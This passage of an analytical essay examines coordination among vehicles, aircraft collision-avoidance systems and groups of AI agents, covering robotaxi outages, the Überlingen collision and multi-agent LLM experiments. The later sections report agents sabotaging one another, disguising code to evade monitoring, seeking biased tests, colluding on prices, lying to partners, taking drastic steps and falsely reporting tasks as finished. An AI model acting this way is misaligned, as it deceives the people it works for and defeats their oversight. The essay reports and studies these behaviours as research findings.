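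The system did face one unplanned fault when a car's battery died during some long runs. The fallback then stopped all the cars instead of switching them to right-of-way rules. This preserved safety but not liveness, and it left the harder fallback to right-of-way rules untested.

### Ten teams and one protocol

In all these tests, one group wrote the software for every vehicle. On public roads, cars from different manufacturers would have to cooperate. The 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge tested this with full-size vehicles on a highway in the Netherlands. According to ERTICO's *Halmstad team Sweden won Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge 2016* (2016), ten European teams took part.

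*Cooperative Automated Maneuvering at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge* (Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition in which the organisers specified the messages and the order of the steps but let each team design its own controller. One task was to cross a T-junction without traffic lights. The cars arrived at times that would have caused a collision if none had adjusted its speed.

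One competing team was from the University of Alcalá in Spain. In *The Experience of DRIVERTIVE-DRIVERless cooperaTIve VEhicle-Team in the 2016 GCDC*, Parra Alonso, Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues describe runs with two competing cars and an organisers' car that had priority. The speed limit was 30 kilometres per hour. The team's car was a Citroën C4 in which a motor pulled the brake pedal with a wire, and a person at the wheel could take over at any time.

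Another team's account, *Cooperative automated driving for various traffic scenarios*, calls interoperability one of the main difficulties of the challenge. A shared set of messages might not be enough to achieve it. For example, two cars could both signal that they were giving way, but one might brake early and gently while the other braked late and hard. For several seconds, the second car would appear not to be giving way.

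The organisers had foreseen one such misunderstanding in the highway task, where two lines of cars had to merge. Several cars might answer a request at once, making it unclear which gap was meant for the merging car. The organisers therefore had each car pair up with particular neighbours and allowed a car to merge only when it held a token that was passed down the line. They also had a tool for checking whether a team's system followed the protocol.

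Despite these difficulties, Parra Alonso and colleagues concluded that very different cars and implementations could cooperate. The winning team was more guarded and acknowledged its own shortcomings in *Team Halmstad Approach to Cooperative Driving in the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge* (2018). The event is good evidence that separate teams can make one protocol work after months of preparation, but much weaker evidence about cars that meet for the first time with nobody ready to brake.

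### How far the physical evidence goes

| Test | Vehicles | Top speed | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khayatian, arrival times | 8 scale cars | 3.5 m/s | Altered controls and disturbed motors |
| Khayatian, rogue car | 2 scale cars | 3 m/s | One car accelerates without permission |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 full-size cars | 4.5 m/s | None |
| Farina and colleagues | 4 scale cars | 1 m/s | None planned |
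| Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, T-junction | 3 full-size cars | 8.3 m/s | Separately designed controllers |

In Dresner and Stone's six-lane simulation, more cars arrived each second than any of these tests used in total. The tests in Ulm were no larger, with three connected cars.

Scale models are also easier to stop than their speeds suggest. In car lengths, a model moving at 3 metres per second is equivalent to a real car moving at 30. The cars in the rogue test could brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, so they could stop in 3 metres, or about five car lengths. A real car braking from 30 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop, or about eleven car lengths. The test was therefore closer to city driving than to motorway driving.

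The most damaging failures have been shown only in simulation. No team appears to have used physical vehicles to reproduce a pile-up in dense traffic, a jammed radio channel, a Sybil attack, a dishonest manager, or two leaders showing green at once. Au and colleagues did cut a robot's motors mid-crossing, but only one other robot could have hit it.

Some of these tests would be cheap. Farina and colleagues could switch off a car's radio at random moments or unplug the controller while cars were crossing, and a collision at 1 metre per second would do little damage.

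## Deployed systems: robotaxi fleets and aircraft

Robotaxis drive through ordinary intersections without using reservation protocols. Each car obeys the lights and signs, watches the traffic with its own sensors and decides when to go. Their record is therefore evidence of what happens when many cars running the same driving software meet the same situation, and when the fallback is a person. It does not test an intersection manager or any peer-to-peer design.

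Aircraft do use a coordination protocol. When two airliners are on a collision course, their onboard computers exchange messages to decide which will climb and which will descend.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

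Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car usually crosses without help, but it sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff and waits for an answer before proceeding. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post the company published three days later.

The city submitted its own records to the commission in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The timeline combines the two filings.

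| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
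| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The car at the substation is only weak evidence against this, since it may have stopped for another reason.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the figures do not measure how often a dark signal caused a stop.

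The city counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. The city considers its count far too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

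### A queue for permission

An example with invented numbers shows why a human fallback can work well for years and then fail when it is most needed. Suppose 20 people each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each of 800 cars needs help about once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute and keeps the staff busy a third of the time. If the requests were independent, more than 40 would arrive in the same minute less than once in a thousand years.

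In a power cut, the requests are not independent. If each car now meets a doubtful signal every eight minutes of driving, the fleet initially sends 100 requests a minute and the backlog grows by 60 cars a minute. The backlog levels off only because waiting cars send no new requests.

Let N be the number of cars, μ the number of requests that the staff can answer each minute, and T the time that a car drives between requests. If the average wait is W, each car sends one request every T + W minutes. Once the backlog is steady, requests arrive as fast as the staff can answer them:

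N / (T + W) = μ

so

W = N/μ − T

With 800 cars, the wait is 800/40 − 8 = 12 minutes. The staff release 40 cars a minute, so 40 × 12 = 480 cars are standing still at any moment. The table shows how much different remedies would help.

| Change | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | 480 |
| Twice as many staff | 2 minutes | 160 |
| Half as many requests from each car | 4 minutes | 160 |
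| Half as many cars | 2 minutes | 80 |

The size of the fleet matters most. With 400 cars the wait is two minutes, and with 800 it is twelve. This fits Waymo's explanation that it introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Removing cars helps most if done early. A car returning to the depot also has to cross dark signals, so a late recall lengthens the queue before shortening it. That may be one reason the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service, although people may also have been reporting cars that had stopped earlier. The example leaves out cars stuck behind other stopped cars, which would make the problem worse.

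### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo has since added an alert that sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that it can react sooner and withdraw cars earlier. It can also tell cars that their region has no power, so that they ask for confirmation less often. Both changes are sensible but specific to power cuts.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans, with stricter requirements as a fleet grows. The queue example supports the city on this point, because staffing that suits a small fleet can fail badly when the fleet doubles.

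Before Waymo published its own explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the staff's suggestions, or that the company might have mishandled an overload of requests. Waymo's account supports the last of these. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so lost connections may have contributed.

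Smith also noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. For example, if staff answered requests strictly in the order they arrived, they could spend time authorizing a car to cross while the car in front of it was still waiting for an answer.

Smith's other objection is about what counts as a safe fallback. Engineers class a car as "level 4" if it needs no human to take over under the conditions it was built for. Smith says that if a car simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in level 3.

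Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

Waymo stopped taking passengers about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the example, the backlog would have built up long before then. A company that waits for clear evidence of a backlog will usually act too late.

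By the following autumn, Waymo was acting earlier. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the company paused all service in San Francisco in November 2026, before a series of storms arrived. Its cars had caused traffic backups during flooding the week before.

### The Fourth of July

Waymo's changes after the power cut did not prevent another mass stranding. On 4 July 2026, crowds gathered in San Francisco to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic afterwards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them.

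Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". Many people in the area also lost phone service, and Koopman told the station that a car without a connection cannot get help. He added that Waymo had only "a few dozen" remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that the cars had stopped in traffic lanes and brought traffic to a standstill (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

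None of these accounts separates the effects of congestion, lost connections and too few staff. The July event is therefore weaker evidence about human confirmation than the December one, for which Waymo itself described the backlog. It still shows that a fleet can get stranded in more than one way, since the traffic lights had not failed in July and marking a region as having no power would have made no difference.

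Barmann also lists two problems from earlier in 2026 that affected Waymo cars well beyond a single street. A software fault let cars drive into flooded streets in San Antonio, and in May the company suspended all freeway trips because of trouble in construction zones. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo off its freeways in November after further construction-zone incidents on Highway 101.

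A state can deal with a bad human driver by taking away one licence. When every car in a fleet runs the same software, a fault in one car is probably present in all of them, so the regulator has to restrict the whole fleet. But one correction can also repair every car. The same trade-off applies to AI agents built on one model.

### Fleets that lose their connection

A human fallback also depends on the network between the car and the staff. WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) uses internal company documents to describe two failures at Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned mainly by General Motors. On 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. On 28 June, nearly 60 cars stopped working over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a server, and as many as 20 of them jammed downtown streets.

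During the May failure, staff could not see where the cars were or talk to the passengers. They also could not steer stopped cars to the side of the road, because the system for doing so needed the same connection. A Cruise spokesperson said that the cars had been able to move over by themselves. Even if they all did, a fallback that shares a connection with the system it backs up will fail when that connection does.

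The first explanation of such an event can be wrong. In August 2023, at least ten Cruise cars blocked a San Francisco street for about 15 minutes, and the company blamed networks overloaded by a large event. KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reported that Cruise then said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car and others had queued behind it. Limited bandwidth still slowed the remote staff trying to help.

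In a larger stoppage on the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), and some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger who heard an automated message about a "network issue" after their car stopped on an elevated ring road. Videos appeared to show other vehicles running into the backs of stopped cars.

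The cars most likely stopped because they lost their connection to Baidu's servers, but this is unconfirmed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a communication failure with the servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, states as fact that the cars lost their connection and stopped where they were, as they were designed to. But Baidu had still not published the cause when the service partly resumed in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

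If that explanation is right, the fallback worked as intended, and the design was the problem. Under Dresner and Stone's protocol, a car that receives no reply waits at the line, where drivers expect cars to stop, but a robotaxi that stops on an elevated road is in the path of everything behind it. One stopped car is a hazard that other drivers can usually get around, but a hundred at once can block a city's main roads.

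Chinese regulators responded by suspending new permits for driverless cars nationwide, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). They also responded with a draft national standard, completed in June 2026, that would require a car to handle the situation safely with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

These stoppages test an assumption behind many safety arguments, that a vehicle in doubt can simply stop. They provide little evidence about agreement between vehicles, because robotaxis do not negotiate with one another.

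### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. The current type, TCAS II, has been in regular use in the United States since 1990, and airliners there must carry it. A guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how it works.

The computer on each aircraft sends radio queries to the transponders of others nearby, which reply with their altitude. From several replies in a row, it works out the distance to the other aircraft and how fast that distance is shrinking. The time left is

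τ = distance / closing speed

Two aircraft ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds before they meet. The system first issues a traffic advisory, prompting the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, instructing them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn.

If both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers must not both choose to climb or both choose to descend. They coordinate as follows:

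1. The computer that first decides to act chooses a direction, based mainly on the two aircraft's altitudes and vertical speeds. It sends a message that limits the other aircraft to the opposite direction.
2. Before choosing its own direction, the other computer checks whether it has received such a message. If it has, it normally accepts the limit.
3. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Each address is unique, so the rule always picks exactly one aircraft.
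4. Both computers repeat their messages about once a second until the danger has passed.

The tie-break works much like the identification numbers in Dresner's leaderless scheme. The protocol is still subject to the two-generals problem, so both computers could choose the same direction if every message were lost. Repeating the messages makes this unlikely, and even if they are all lost, the choice based on altitude usually sends the higher aircraft up and the lower one down.

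The FAA reports that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it also causes a few. This figure comes from safety studies that model encounters between aircraft. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and it relies on other aircraft reporting their altitude correctly. A false altitude could therefore mislead it, as false positions misled the traffic-light program that Chen and colleagues attacked.

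TCAS is good evidence that two machines can coordinate within seconds, without a manager, using a small set of messages and a fixed tie-break. It is weaker evidence about intersections, because cars cannot pass above or below one another. An intersection protocol also has to schedule every vehicle, whereas most flights never need a resolution advisory.

### The Überlingen collision

TCAS relies on pilots to carry out its advisories, and pilots also take instructions from controllers. On the night of 1 July 2002, TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions as two aircraft approached each other near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. A centre in Zurich was controlling both.

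The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU). The controller noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's TCAS then advised its crew to climb, but they continued to descend. The Boeing's crew also descended, as their TCAS advised.

| Time | Events on the Boeing |
|---|---|
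| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the crew to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises them to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The crew tell Zurich that they are descending on TCAS advice |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The two computers had coordinated correctly. The Boeing first reached a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. If the Tupolev had climbed at the same rate, the aircraft would have moved apart by

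2 × 1,500 × 36/60 = 1,800 feet

in the 36 seconds between the advisory and the collision, or somewhat less after allowing for reaction times.

TCAS worked independently of the control centre, so the controller had to rely on the crews to report their advisories. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after being told to descend, only 13 seconds before the collision. The same danger arises when one car at an intersection switches to a peer-to-peer protocol while the others still follow a manager.

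The BFU found that the rules on TCAS from the international regulator, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to say the Tupolev's crew simply disobeyed the system. The BFU also blamed the company that ran the control centre, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

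The Überlingen collision shows that a working protocol can fail when its participants also take orders from someone outside it and no clear rule establishes which orders take priority. One accident cannot show how often such orders conflict with the protocol, or that controllers make flying less safe. Controllers normally separate aircraft long before TCAS would intervene.

### New rules and new software

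The main rule change was that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, now gives a TCAS resolution advisory priority over a controller's instruction, according to Code7700's *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account of the accident. According to US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

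There was a reasonable case for putting the controller's instructions ahead of TCAS advice. A controller can see all the traffic in the area, and an aircraft that suddenly climbs or descends on TCAS advice might come too close to a third aircraft. Early FAA studies suggested this was unlikely, because 90 per cent of conflicts needed a vertical movement of less than 300 feet. In practice, pilots often moved much farther than that and disrupted controllers' plans, so the next version of the software was designed to produce fewer advisories and smaller manoeuvres.

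The case for following TCAS over the controller is stronger in the last half-minute before a possible collision. TCAS chooses each aircraft's advisory on the assumption that the other aircraft will follow its own, and the controller may not know that either advisory exists. A crew that follows the controller instead may cause the collision that the advisories were meant to prevent.

Engineers also changed the software to cope better with a crew that does the opposite of what TCAS advises. At Überlingen, the Boeing's TCAS advised its crew to descend faster while the Tupolev was also descending. Version 7.1 allows more reversals of advisories in such cases. If it detected that both aircraft were descending, it could advise the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, as the Tupolev's crew were already doing. The FAA links this change to both Überlingen and a 2001 near-collision in Japan,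 in which pilots also manoeuvred against the advisory.

The same update replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because pilots who heard the old wording sometimes increased their rate of climb or descent when they should have reduced it. Neither problem came from the messages between the aircraft. The standard for version 7.1 was approved in June 2008, six years after the collision, and the FAA did not expect aircraft to be using it until 2010 or 2011. It is now required in European airspace, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*.

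## Experiments with groups of AI agents

The computers on two airliners can coordinate because both follow the same rules, but AI agents from different developers may have learned different ones. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* with the problem of making way for an emergency vehicle.

In one experiment, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model received extra training. One learned to pull over to the right, as drivers do in the United States, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each road scene in words, and the two copies then chose their actions. Copies without the extra training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the pair with conflicting conventions failed in 31.

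The difference is far too large to be chance, but the researchers built it in, since each model did what it had been trained to do. The models also could not agree on a convention beforehand. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same goal can often solve such a problem by having one announce its action and the rest follow. The study therefore shows that two competent drivers can be incompatible, but not that they would remain so if they could talk.

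### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents that think alike can make the same choice when they need to make different ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the company had groups of its Claude models work together. In one, 30 agents started building a game at the same time. Each had to name a branch, which is a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

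Adding each agent's number to its branch name would have prevented the clash, much as identification numbers break ties in Dresner's leaderless scheme.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. The figures don't show how many jobs the repeated requests kept out, because the queue might have had room for only 117. But the repeated requests were clearly wasteful, and Dresner and Stone's intersection manager prevents them by briefly ignoring any car it has just refused.

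*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers, a classic deadlock puzzle, to study identical choices. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat, just as the four cars on the two-by-two grid could not move.

The researchers had language models play the philosophers, moving simultaneously and without exchanging messages. Deadlock rates ranged from 25 per cent of games for GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players that moved at random deadlocked in only 13 per cent of games. The researchers then changed the game for Gemini, which had done worst.

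| Change to the game | Games that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| A rule about which fork to take first | 0% |
| An instruction to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

Under the fork rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. On the first turn, two pairs of neighbours each reach for a shared fork, so two forks stay free and somebody can eat on the next turn. The larger table probably helped simply because a deadlock requires every fork to be held at once, which is less likely with ten forks. Random players also did better at the larger table.

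Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines the outcome, not the model's capability. Their claim about the protocol is well supported, at least for Gemini. But they go too far in ruling out capability, because GPT-5.2 deadlocked much less often than Gemini under the same rules.

Their measure of deadlock is also strict, because it counts any moment when every fork is taken and nobody has two, even though a philosopher can put a fork down. Grok 4.1 deadlocked in 70 per cent of games but served almost as many meals per turn as GPT-5.2. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) used a measure that was too lenient, since agents could earn a high score in games where nobody ate.

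### Agreeing on a number

Even when every message arrives, agents may not reach a decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. The honest agents had no reason to prefer one number to another, and the group succeeded if they all agreed on one of their starting numbers within 50 rounds.

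Agents running a simple program could agree on a number after one exchange, for example by always taking the lowest. Groups of Qwen3 models succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs, although every member was honest. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6 per cent of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3 per cent. Warning the larger model that Byzantine agents might be present reduced its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, even though there were none.

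Adding one real Byzantine agent to eight honest ones made success much rarer. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom accepted a bad number, so they lost liveness rather than safety. The voting rule made timeouts more likely because it required two-thirds of all members to vote to stop. With four Byzantine agents in a group of twelve, one honest agent could keep the game going by voting to continue.

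In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested a remedy from control theory on 15 honest copies of a small Llama model. Without the remedy, the copies often failed to agree, even when there were few enough Byzantine agents that agreement could in theory be guaranteed. The remedy is a filter that sorts the numbers sent to each agent and removes the f highest and f lowest before the agent receives them. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed when f was 6, with ten runs per case.

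| Byzantine agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even when no agents were lying, because the numbers that remained were already close together. It also worked when the exact number of liars was unknown. But the test favored the filter, because the Byzantine agents had instructions to push the others towards very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes. As Anand and Pappas acknowledge, a liar that proposed a plausible number could get past it. Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures.

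Another possible defence is to trust the agents that report the most confidence in their answers, but *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that a lying agent can report high confidence too.

Some groups do converge without help. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that a thousand agents choosing between two meaningless options began to agree, even though they weren't rewarded for it. Drifting towards one of two options is easier than settling on one of 51 numbers before a deadline, and agents at an intersection always have a deadline.

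### Trusting the wrong source

An AI agent can receive false information from a source it has no obvious reason to doubt, just as a car with a valid signature can send a false position. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts were scripts, and one of them gave false reports at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict a true one. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

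The agents chose worse routes as the bad scout lied more. The Sonnet models, smaller versions of Claude, fell to 62 per cent accuracy, while the newer and more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

Being less trusting would not help in Anthropic's "hidden profile" test. Four agents choose between two options, for example two candidates for a job. The facts that all four know favour the wrong candidate, and the decisive facts are each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a majority for the right option in about 85 per cent of 400 runs, but groups of other models managed only 17 to 36 per cent. If each of the four agents had simply tossed a coin, at least three would have voted for the right option in

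5/16 = 31 per cent

of runs. For most models, discussion was therefore little better than tossing coins, or worse.

Anthropic warns that correcting one of these failures may make the other worse, because an agent that learns to doubt unusual reports will also doubt another agent that has a crucial fact. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can have both skills despite this risk.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a brief comment about one agent's status could lead a group to reject correct advice. Five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second recommended the right treatment, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended the wrong one. The group chose the right treatment in all ten runs when the researchers did not comment on the third agent's status. When they told the last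 two agents that the third was highly experienced but could be wrong, the group chose the wrong treatment in all ten runs. Ten runs is a small sample, but a complete reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect may still be specific to that one medical case.

Their evidence that agents follow a majority is weaker. A summarising agent had to judge a false news story after hearing from ten other agents, and it called the story true in 6 of 10 runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that it followed the majority, but in four of those six runs, more agents had called the story false than true. The popularity and official appearance of the story's sources may explain the errors better.

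### Coalitions and price fixing

Coordination between sellers hurts their customers, unlike coordination between cars at an intersection, which benefits everyone. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Competition also pushes identical sellers towards a single price, so matching prices alone would not prove collusion; the test is how far the price stays above cost.

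Huang and colleagues set such a threshold. Their three sellers paid 10 for each unit and could send one another messages. A run counted as collusion if the price rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the instructions recommended thinking long term, and three of five when the instructions also gave the sellers a patient personality. Huang and colleagues expect collusion to increase as agents become more capable and more human-like, but differences this small in samples of five are weak evidence for that.

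In another of their experiments, three agents needed a shared processor for ten hours each, in one stage of six hours and another of four. Only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford for both stages. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, agent A used this power to promote C, and it never promoted B. When promotion was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used

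6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours

and B was left with nothing.

Huang and colleagues class this as a monopoly, and it was certainly unfair to B, but the coalition finished two jobs, while the original order would have finished none. Under that order, every agent would have completed its first stage, using 18 of the cheap hours between them. The two left would have been too few for anyone's second stage, which would have cost $600 at the higher price when each agent had only $500. As with "first come, first served" at an intersection, a rule that treats everyone equally can waste most of the capacity.

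An agent that controls information can take advantage of the others without forming a coalition. In a third experiment, one drone had to tell a second drone the values of the places they were about to explore, and it gave false values in all eight runs. In the published example, the columns for true and reported values appear to be swapped. If they are, the lying drone got 8 points and its partner got 4.

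### Three agents on one server

In one experiment, Anthropic gave agents goals that could not all be met. Three copies of the same model each had to convert the same program, running on a shared server, into a different programming language. At first, the agents had no information about one another. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs and began sabotaging in return. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to have its version of the program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone.

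Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to settle the matter. The rest were still unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unresolved, with dozens in the latter group. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

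The behaviour was sometimes harsher than that figure suggests. In some Mythos runs, one agent first locked the others out and only later restored their access. Users also did not always get what they had asked for when the agents reached a truce. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to find out which language ran the program fastest, and the losers abandoned their assignments. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

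A reservation system would not have solved this problem. If each agent had exclusive use of the server for an hour, it could spend that hour undoing the previous agent's work. Taking turns lets two cars cross an intersection, but it doesn't let one program be written entirely in three languages. Somebody has to decide between the three instructions, and asking a person to do so is much more practical here than at an intersection, where a car may arrive in eight seconds. In many of the successful runs, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene.

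### Two weeks in a live system

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents ordinary tools: email accounts, a group chat, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four of the agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike Anthropic, the researchers did not design the conflicts in advance. They had twenty AI researchers try to break the agents for two weeks in February 2026.

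The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then asked Ash to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after she twice approved a more drastic step, it reset its email program, announced that the account had been reset, and lost access to its own mail. It had not properly checked whether the secret was gone.

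In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the system's state showed they had not. The equivalent at an intersection would be a car that sends Done while it is still on the tiles. Dresner and Stone's manager can tolerate this because it relies on the reserved times, but agents that build on one another's reports have no such protection unless something checks the work.

*Agents of Chaos* is more realistic than the other experiments in that its agents dealt with real people over many days. It is less realistic in that the researchers ignored the software's security advice against letting such agents take messages from strangers, and people started most of the agents' actions. Shapira and colleagues say they set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do.

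Real systems have also had problems between agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that during 2026, agents from leading developers coordinated with one another when they were supposed to be working separately.

### What made large teams work

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents had together written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026) describes the work in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

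Anthropic had already produced such a proof in September, using dozens of agents and a human director over 11 days. In the early attempts, agents lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared platform that solved this problem. The platform kept a map of which statements depended on which, so any agent could look up what still needed a proof.

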